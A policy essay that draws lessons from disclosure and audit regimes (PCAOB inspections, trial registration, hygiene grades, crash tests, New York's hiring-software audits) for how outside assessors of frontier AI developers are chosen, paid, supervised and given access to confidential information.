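### Company accounts and the inspection of auditors

Companies on American stock exchanges have had to publish regular accounts since 1934. Economists long disagreed about whether this helped investors. George Benston, in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973), compared companies that had already published their sales figures with those the law forced to start, and found no measurable benefit.

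In 1964 Congress extended the law's disclosure duties to large companies whose shares traded through dealers instead of on an exchange, which gave researchers a better comparison. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, followed share prices from when the extension was proposed until it took effect. The companies with the most new duties gained between 11.5% and 22.1% relative to similar companies that already had to disclose. Investors apparently expected disclosure to be worth more than it cost, perhaps because managers under scrutiny would waste less of shareholders' money.

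Smaller companies have often left a market rather than meet its disclosure rules. Around 2000, companies quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic market for shares in small companies, had to start filing accounts with the SEC or be removed. Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that most of the companies that had not filed before moved to a market without the requirement. Companies that already filed accounts saw their share prices rise, and their shares became easier to trade.

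*Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) studied companies that stopped reporting to the SEC while their shares continued to trade. Share prices fell sharply when companies announced the decision. Some were in financial trouble or wanted to save money, but the evidence suggested that others had controlling insiders who wanted less scrutiny. AI developers can similarly avoid disclosure under the state laws by keeping a model in-house.

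After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. However, American companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, as Duflo and colleagues recount, but Congress did not do so.

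*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors that the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, could inspect with those it could not. Foreign companies listed in the United States need auditors registered with the PCAOB, but some countries, including China, refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a credible recheck of auditors' work improves audits even when the client pays the auditor.

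Inspection has not made financial audits reliable. Staff at the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reported that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 39% of the audits they inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

The KPMG scandal shows why inspectors should not announce in advance which audits they will examine. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG obtained confidential lists of planned inspections, and KPMG staff reworked the files for those audits. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams.

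In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the final law left it out.

### Clinical trial results

A drug company that runs ten trials and publishes the best two can make a useless drug look effective. A 2007 US law therefore requires the sponsors of many trials to register them on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov and post the results there, favourable or not, usually within a year of completion.

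*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covered 4,209 trials whose results were due. Of these, 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all by September 2019. Drug companies, which had the most money at stake, complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the Food and Drug Administration had not imposed any.

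The trial register was still valuable because it let outsiders count the missing results. Each entry names a trial, its sponsor and its completion date, so anyone can see which sponsors are late to report. A similar register of AI evaluations would make it easier to check a developer's list of unreported tests.

Registration may also have changed the results researchers publish. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers who must name their main measure in advance cannot switch to a more favourable one afterwards. But existing care also improved over these decades, which made it harder for new treatments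 to show a benefit, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards, marked A, B or C, for restaurants to display in their windows so that diners could compare them before going in. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5%, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

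Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after the study. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators had cited the fall in admissions in 61% of the debates it identified.

The original study used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended them to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994, during one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, and were already falling before the first card went up. When they applied the original method to other counties in Southern California, they found nearly the same benefit there, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy. Correcting a restrictive assumption in the statistical model also removed the effect.

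Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal that the decline held up in comparison with central and Northern California but was not significant in comparison with the rest of Southern California. This concession damages their case, because the southern counties had shared the outbreak and are the fairest comparison. However, the reanalysis does not prove that grades had no effect on health. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, and Ho and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of their paper that better study designs could miss even a large effect.

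They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers. Other evidence suggests that diners respond when they see a score at the right moment. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with San Francisco and the review site Yelp. Showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others, and a prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received one warning were less likely to get a second.

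Higher inspection scores are harder to interpret, because inspectors may have become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence of this in Los Angeles. *Fudging the Nudge*, Daniel Ho's study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found grade inflation in San Diego and large differences between inspectors in New York. The restaurants did not pay these inspectors, but anyone who grades a business face to face may find it easier to give an A than to defend a B. Removing the assessor's financial interest therefore does not remove every reason to be lenient.

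### Crash tests

Euro NCAP, a European programme backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, began publishing crash-test ratings in 1997. It crashes cars under the same conditions and rates them in stars. Carmakers complained that nobody could meet the four-star standard, but a Volvo did within months. The Rover 100 earned one star, its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it within the year.

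Euro NCAP star ratings also predicted injury risk in real crashes. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) compared injuries in the two cars involved in the same collision. Cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating.

In the United States, insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which runs its own crash tests. Insurers lose money when a dangerous car gets a good rating, so they have reason to want strict tests. In 2012 the institute introduced a harder test, in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. The first 11 cars tested were all luxury or near-luxury models, and only three performed acceptably or better. Manufacturers then redesigned their vehicles.

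Some carmakers redesigned only the driver's side, which was the side the institute tested. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned its top rating, and only one did as well. Manufacturers had designed for the test rather than the danger it was meant to measure, much as AI developers can tune a model to a benchmark. The institute could discover this because it could obtain the cars and change the test without the manufacturers' permission.

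### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the closest precedent for compulsory AI audits. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for racial and gender bias, publish the results, and tell applicants about the software. Breaking the law can cost up to $1,500 per violation per day.

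The audit calculates an impact ratio. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply with Local Law 144.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and the researchers who organised the search found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

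These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see how it decided. Of 26 employers that answered a survey for the study, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or is exempt. ClinicalTrials.gov avoids much of this problem by listing the trials.

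The published audits were suspiciously favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed an audit with two low ratios from its website before the students began their search.

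Hiding a bad result may have been cheaper than publishing it. A year of violations at the top daily rate would cost $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a larger discrimination case. The city fined nobody in the first year. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers avoided the issue by giving up the software. That may have protected some applicants, but nobody knows whether the human recruiters were fairer.

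The audits were also hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law does not specify whether an auditor should test the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. An employer may also base its audit on data from other companies that use the same software. Applicants had little use for the reports because people who need a job can rarely turn one down over the ratios in an audit.

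A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the state's auditors found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agency promised improvements.

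### When disclosure changed behaviour

The table compares the cases on four conditions that seem to matter: whether results were comparable, whether anyone could act on them, whether the assessor gained from leniency, and whether someone credible checked the work.

| Case | Comparable results | Who could act | Reason for leniency | Recheck | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Yes | Regulator | Factory chose and paid | Rare | Little; many reports were false |
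| Gujarat, new system | Yes | Regulator | Mostly removed | Random, unannounced | Truer reports; worst polluters improved |
| US company accounts | Yes | Investors, regulators | Company chooses and pays | PCAOB inspections | Better audits where inspectors had access |
| US trial results | Largely | Doctors, researchers | Sponsors report on themselves | Outsiders can count missing results | Many results published, often late |
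| Los Angeles hygiene grades | Yes, if inspectors agree | Diners | No fee, but some signs of drift | Repeat inspections | Higher scores; effect on health unproven |
| Crash tests | Yes | Car buyers | Little | Road accidents | Safer designs, sometimes only where tested |
| New York hiring audits | Poorly | Applicants, with little choice | Employer chooses and pays | State review after two years | Few audits; some employers dropped the software |

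Gujarat's old system shows that comparable results and a powerful regulator are not enough. Auditors used a standard form, and the regulator was willing to cut off a factory's electricity, but it could not act on violations that the auditors hid.

The evidence conflicts on whether a recheck can work alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that rechecks give auditors only weak incentives if factories still choose whom to hire, because a reputation for leniency will keep bringing in work. Lamoreaux's findings suggest that inspections improved company audits anyway. The difference may lie in the penalties. The PCAOB can fine an audit firm or bar it from the market, so a large firm that is lenient with one client could lose many others. An AI assessor with only two or three possible clients has less business to lose from such a penalty and depends more on keeping each client happy.

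Car buyers protect themselves by choosing a safer car, but the people harmed by an AI model may not be its customers, so a clear grade might do little to change what customers buy. Regulators and insurers have stronger reasons to act on findings, as the regulator did in Gujarat.

The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney ten days later with the same instruments, but a second AI assessor could repeat a test only if the developer had kept the model checkpoint and test harness and recorded the settings.

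## Choosing, paying and supervising the assessors

Like the researchers in Gujarat, a government that wants outsiders to check AI developers has to decide who chooses the assessors, who pays them and who rechecks their work. It also has to decide who is competent to be an assessor. Most American laws and bills so far set conditions for assessors but let the developer choose and pay them.

| Law or proposal | Who may assess | Who picks | Who pays | Who checks the assessor |
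|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent third party with suitable experience | Developer | Developer | State receives a redacted report |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Registered auditors; approved verification organisations | Developer | Developer | Government Operations Agency |
| California panel's proposals | Licensed verification organisations | Possibly the state | Developer, plus a surcharge | State, which could revoke licences |
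| New York bills | Anyone without a financial stake; from 2029, accredited verifiers only | Developer | Developer | State office |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Competent third party with no shared financial interest | Developer | Developer | Commerce Department receives a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing review | Licensed verification organisations | Developer | Developer | Commerce Department, which could revoke licences and order repeat assessments |

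### Compulsory audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

The Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the auditor must report whether the developer complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have enough authority. The auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, and the developer must give it the materials it needs. However, no state body has an explicit right to read the unredacted report, so officials may struggle to judge how carefully the audit was done.

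A compliance audit can be only as demanding as the framework it checks. If a developer has promised only to "consider" outside testing, the auditor could recommend a firmer commitment but would still have to report that the developer complied.

The FRONTIER Act would require a similar yearly audit. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. The report must name everyone who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts, but an auditor would still want the developer to hire it again the next year.

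The largest developers would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to review them continuously. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate and whether the company follows them. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to soften a finding before officials read it.

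To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff. Because each applicant proposes its own methods, developers could look for the IVO with the easiest plan. The Commerce Department could limit this through the minimum requirements for assessments that the bill requires it to write.

### California's register and verification organisations

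Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate the people who sell AI audits. Neither law requires a developer to obtain an audit, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone offering or conducting a covered audit in California to register first with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that tests whether a model can help design a pathogen would therefore probably not need to register, unless the test were part of such an audit.

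Registration provides little evidence of competence. An auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not review its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

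SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs), which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. Each must report every year on its methods, its governance and any funding that bears on its independence.

An audit under SB 813 may give a company some protection in court. If someone sues over harm from the company's model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. One law firm considers the phrase unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit that found serious faults the company never fixed could presumably hurt its defence, which might discourage some companies from commissioning one.

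An earlier version of SB 813 would have gone much further by shielding developers from liability if they met an accredited organisation's standards. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, criticised that approach in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut took a middle course in its 2026 AI law, creating a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them.

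Any legal benefit gives companies a reason to volunteer for an audit, but also a reason to seek an easy one, as banks did with credit ratings. A safer rule would let the court consider what the auditor examined and whether the company fixed the problems, and give little weight to the certificate alone.

### The November recommendations

On 18 September, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought the state's deadlines forward. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor register by 1 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. In the order, Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November on whether to require on-site auditors at frontier laboratories and outside checks of safety filings.

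The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommended making both standards and verification mandatory. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set the baseline standards and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. IVOs would have less room to compete by offering lenient rules, because the state would decide what counts as safe enough and they would choose only how to test for it.

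The panel also recommended that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations instead of letting companies hire them. The state would license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lost their independence or expertise, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, one of the panel's four experts, has long argued for licensed private verifiers.

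None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised quick action on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns, but it is less clear how much priority he will give the auditing proposals.

### New York's verifier bills and the EU code

A bill introduced in May in the New York State Senate (2026) would add to the RAISE Act a yearly check by an outside verifier. The verifier would assess whether the developer followed its framework and where the framework is too vague to judge compliance. It would also check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk contradict the verifier's findings. In July, the New York State Assembly (2026) received a bill with the same provisions.

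The developer could hire any verifier until the end of 2028, provided neither had a financial stake in the other. From 2029 it could use only verifiers accredited by the state. An assessor may be reluctant to criticise a company where she hopes to work, so regulators could also stop a verifier's employees from joining a frontier developer for a period after they leave.

Under the bills, the verifier would publish the summary of its report, and state officials could read the full text on request. Both provisions improve on the Illinois law, under which the developer publishes the summary and controls the redactions. However, the developer would still choose its verifier, even after accreditation begins.

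The EU's code of practice asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models. Evaluators need expertise in the risk and in model testing, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect confidential information. A developer can go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the developer searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

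The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could abuse it by offering low fees or a contract that no independent evaluator would sign. The AI Office could guard against this by asking for the terms the developer offered and the reasons evaluators gave for refusing them.

### Ways to choose and pay an assessor

Supporters of letting developers hire their own assessors argue that private organisations understand the technology better than a government agency and that competition will keep their methods current. In Hadfield's version, called "regulatory markets", the government licenses private regulators and every developer must buy oversight from one of them. LawAI objects that competition may reward leniency because the company under review is the customer. Corporate bond ratings support this objection, since they became less accurate as Fitch won business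 from its rivals. The threat of losing a licence could counteract this pressure, provided the regulator can detect leniency. Inspections do seem to have improved company audits, which clients also pay for.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. An evaluator could then criticise one developer without losing its fee. But if each developer still chose which evaluators to give access, an evaluator would have to stay on good terms with the developer to get more work. The companies might also want to keep the fund small and agree on little else. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest agreements that combine several years of funding with access to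 models, including internal ones, so that a company can't quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

A public body could assign the assessors, as in the Gujarat experiment, so that the developer no longer controls who gets future work. But frontier AI has few assessors, and they specialise in different risks, so a random draw might send hacking specialists to judge a biological risk. The public body could instead draw from a shortlist for each subject and let the developer object only for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest. Even a draw between two qualified organisations would stop the developer from dropping the stricter one.

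Government evaluators don't need the developer's money, and they can use secret intelligence about what hostile states or terrorists are trying to do. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a team of evaluators, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. Political leaders may also dislike findings that delay their own country's products. Governments could respond by limiting their testers to threats that require classified knowledge and leaving the rest to outside organisations. Several governments could also test the same model, so that no single government can bury an unwelcome result.

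LawAI proposes that the law require developers to carry liability insurance instead of relying on verifiers they hire. Insurers would have their own money at stake. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion of damage, and better safeguards would cut the yearly chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%. The insurer's expected losses would fall from $20 million to $10 million a year, so it could profitably spend up to $10 million a year on inspections or lower premiums to secure those safeguards. A developer could still shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay claims for any risks it missed.

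Compulsory insurance works less well for the largest disasters. If an incident caused $100 billion of damage, the insurer in this example would still lose only $1 billion and would have little reason to pay for protection against the rest. Insurers also have almost no past claims from which to estimate the risk, whereas car insurers see many crashes every year. Even so, an insurer that could lose $1 billion has far more reason to be strict than an auditor that only collects a fee. Compulsory insurance could therefore improve checks on smaller, more frequent harms, such as break-ins, even if it can't replace other checks on catastrophic risk.

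An industry body could follow the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and the SEC supervises. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The industry could provide money and technical staff quickly, and one organisation could test every company's models in the same way.

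Nguyen and colleagues compare assessors' funding to the issuer-pays model in credit ratings. FINRA gives public members a majority on its board, but these members can acquire conflicts of interest and drift from the public's priorities. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore separate the work. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Companies could fund shared testing software, while organisations with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. This would protect the standards better than a public majority on the board alone, but it would need money from outside the industry every year.

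For the next few years, a compulsory common fund with public assignment seems the most promising arrangement. It deals with both payment and selection, and it could start before insurers are able to price catastrophic risk. The evidence from Gujarat is encouraging, although it comes from factories whose pollution was much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model.

### Checking the assessors

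Brundage and colleagues have proposed an "auditor of auditors" to supervise the organisations checking AI developers, much as the PCAOB supervises financial auditors. Such a body could read assessors' working papers, repeat some of their tests without warning, and compare what different assessors concluded about the same model.

A supervisor would compete with assessors for the same scarce experts, but it would need fewer of them. If it repeated a fifth of the work, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings, it would need roughly one expert for every five the assessors employed. It would also need secure funding, since a supervisor that depended on assessors' fees might hesitate to close an assessor down.

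The FRONTIER Act would give part of this role to the Commerce Department. The department could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. It would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that misled officials, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are.

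The bill would also have the department revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the developer failed to make. This rewards an assessor for reporting problems, but it may also lead an assessor to list every conceivable fault to avoid blame, much as rating agencies seem to have issued defensive downgrades after Dodd-Frank. A report with 200 recommendations might protect the IVO while making the three important ones hard to find. Regulators could discourage this by requiring each IVO to rank its recommendations and by tracking how often its most serious warnings proved justified.

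Victims of a catastrophe would have little chance of successfully suing the IVO. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over a catastrophic risk in a model they assessed, except when wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. If a careless IVO missed a flaw that led to $5 billion of property damage but no injuries, nobody could sue it.

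Some protection from liability is reasonable, because a single large judgment could bankrupt a small nonprofit. The market for asset-backed securities froze when rating agencies refused to accept new legal risks, and AI assessors might also refuse the work. But the bill would protect negligent assessors almost completely. A cap on damages, perhaps at several times the assessor's fee, would still give assessors a financial reason to be careful.

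Siegel-Singh argues that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of their work. Publishing results costs little compared with an official inspection and might encourage more careful work, but outsiders can examine only what the contract allows the evaluator to publish.

### How many assessors there are and what they would cost

There is no official count of qualified assessors, and even California's register will mainly list auditors of legal compliance. The four organisations in OpenAI's programme give some idea of how small the field is. One of them, METR, also works inside Anthropic, so two of the leading developers rely partly on the same evaluator. If METR's methods miss a type of flaw, both companies' models may pass with it. Nguyen and colleagues judge that no institution, public or private, has yet carried out frontier evaluation at scale.

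A full assessment also requires many kinds of expertise. Guidelines for policymakers by O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and recommend examining the incentives inside a company as well as its technology. Few organisations could cover all of this. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment, but the IVO would remain responsible for the whole.

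Apollo's assignment at OpenAI took six people four months, or two person-years. Keeping a team of that size at each of five developers all year would take 30 people, and keeping two separate teams at each would take 60. At an assumed $500,000 per person, including overheads, one team would cost $3 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's highest tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, so one team would cost a developer at that threshold about 0.1% of its AI spending. Computing power and specialist laboratory work would cost extra, but the shortage of people is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

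Governments fund their own assessment institutes, and some private assessors charge developers. METR has traditionally relied on donations rather than fees, but it needs developers' cooperation. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

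California's panel would add a surcharge to auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Taxing audits seems a poor choice, because a developer that commissioned extra checks would pay more than one that did the minimum. A levy based on AI spending could raise the same money without penalising developers for extra checks.

The laws and bills also deal with the shortage in different ways. Illinois sets a fixed start date, which gives assessors a reason to expand but may push developers to hire unqualified assessors if too few qualified ones are ready. New York's bills would delay accreditation until 2029. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one with capacity for the work, so a slow department could postpone the duty indefinitely. A fixed date combined with temporary help from government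 evaluators would avoid both indefinite delay and the use of unqualified assessors.

Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a profession with stable careers. They suggest paying for students' education in return for public service, as American intelligence agencies do to compete with private-sector salaries. They also want rules on conflicts of interest, so that working as an evaluator is no longer mainly a step towards a job at a frontier company. These measures would take years to produce experienced assessors.

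### What researchers and governments have asked for

In the September 2026 letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators urged developers to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that companies admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel. If companies agreed, the evaluators who signed would gain work and influence, but others could also find their mistakes more easily.

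Admitting several groups would reduce a developer's power over each of them. A company can quietly decline to renew one critical evaluator's contract, but replacing three at once would attract attention. Editorial control also matters, because an evaluator with complete access is of limited use to the public if the developer can rewrite its conclusions. Of the US measures, New York's bills come closest to providing this control because the verifier would publish its own summary, though it would have to leave out trade secrets and security details.

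The joint statement by nearly 30 countries, which the Finnish foreign ministry reported, calls for independent AI evaluations but doesn't create them. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, suggested that mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest companies to follow the statement's guidelines. O'Shaughnessy doubts that an international framework can succeed before the United States has a domestic one. Most of the leading developers are American, so he is probably right about a binding system, but other countries could still agree on common rules for independence and recognise each other's assessors.

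### Warning signs that an assessor is not independent

None of these signs proves on its own that an assessment is biased, and some are hard to avoid in such a small field, but several together are a good reason to seek a second opinion.

- The developer chose the assessor and can replace it without giving a reason.
- One developer or its investors provide a large share of the assessor's income, including free computing power.
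- Payment, renewal of the contract or future access depends on the result, even informally.
- The developer can edit, delay or block the report.
- The developer received an informal opinion before it formally hired the assessor, or approached other assessors whose views it has not disclosed.
- The assessor also sells the developer advice, or is judging safeguards that it helped design.
- Members of the team recently worked for the developer, own shares in it or are discussing jobs there.
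- The report does not state who paid, who did the work, or which requests for information the developer refused.
- The assessor has reviewed many models or companies and has never published a serious criticism of a client.
- No regulator or second assessor can read the full report and repeat part of the work.

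## Giving assessors access while protecting trade secrets

On 5 November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic had given METR internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and had let it interview staff. But the company redacted many passages of the report before publication. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's warning that the redacted passages included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

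Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he justified the redactions by saying that details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could help other companies speed up too, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. Both reasons may be sound, but readers can't tell which one applies to each redaction.

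### Four reasons to withhold information

Without commercial secrecy, a rival might copy in weeks a training method that took a developer two years to perfect. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a person familiar with past dealings, who said that information the laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. The developer knows best what disclosure would cost it, but it also gains from hiding embarrassing findings. It should therefore propose commercial redactions, and somebody without a stake in the company, such as a regulator, should settle disputes.

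Security redactions protect people outside the company. A report might describe a working method for getting past a model's safeguards against biological weapons, or reveal where a company stores its model weights. Nobody can take back such details once they are public, so the developer should be able to remove them immediately, and a government body with security expertise should check the decision afterwards. Redactions based on McCandlish's argument that disclosure would help rivals go faster need a stricter check, because that argument could justify hiding almost any useful technique.

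Records of how customers use a model are valuable to an assessor because the model may behave differently outside tests, but they can contain medical questions or another company's source code. Privacy law and the customers' contracts should determine who may read them, since neither the developer nor the assessor can waive a customer's privacy. An assessor can usually publish the number of incidents without identifying anyone, so privacy is rarely a good reason to suppress a finding.

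Legal privilege covers confidential communications in which a client seeks a lawyer's advice. A company that shows these communications to an assessor may lose the privilege, and an opponent in court could then demand to read them. OpenAI has good reason to worry about this while California is suing it. However, the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege protects communications, not the facts discussed in them. A developer can withhold its lawyer's memo about a break-in, but sending the server logs to the lawyer does not make the logs privileged. Courts should keep deciding disputes over privilege.

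### What counts as a trade secret

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and if the information has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot easily discover it by proper means. State laws and the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets use similar definitions.

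A recipe for mixing training data would probably qualify as a trade secret. The bare fact that a model failed a safety test seems less likely to, because a rival cannot use it to build a better model. A developer would have a weak case for protecting that fact just because a rival could use it in advertising, since almost any bad news about a product would then be a trade secret.

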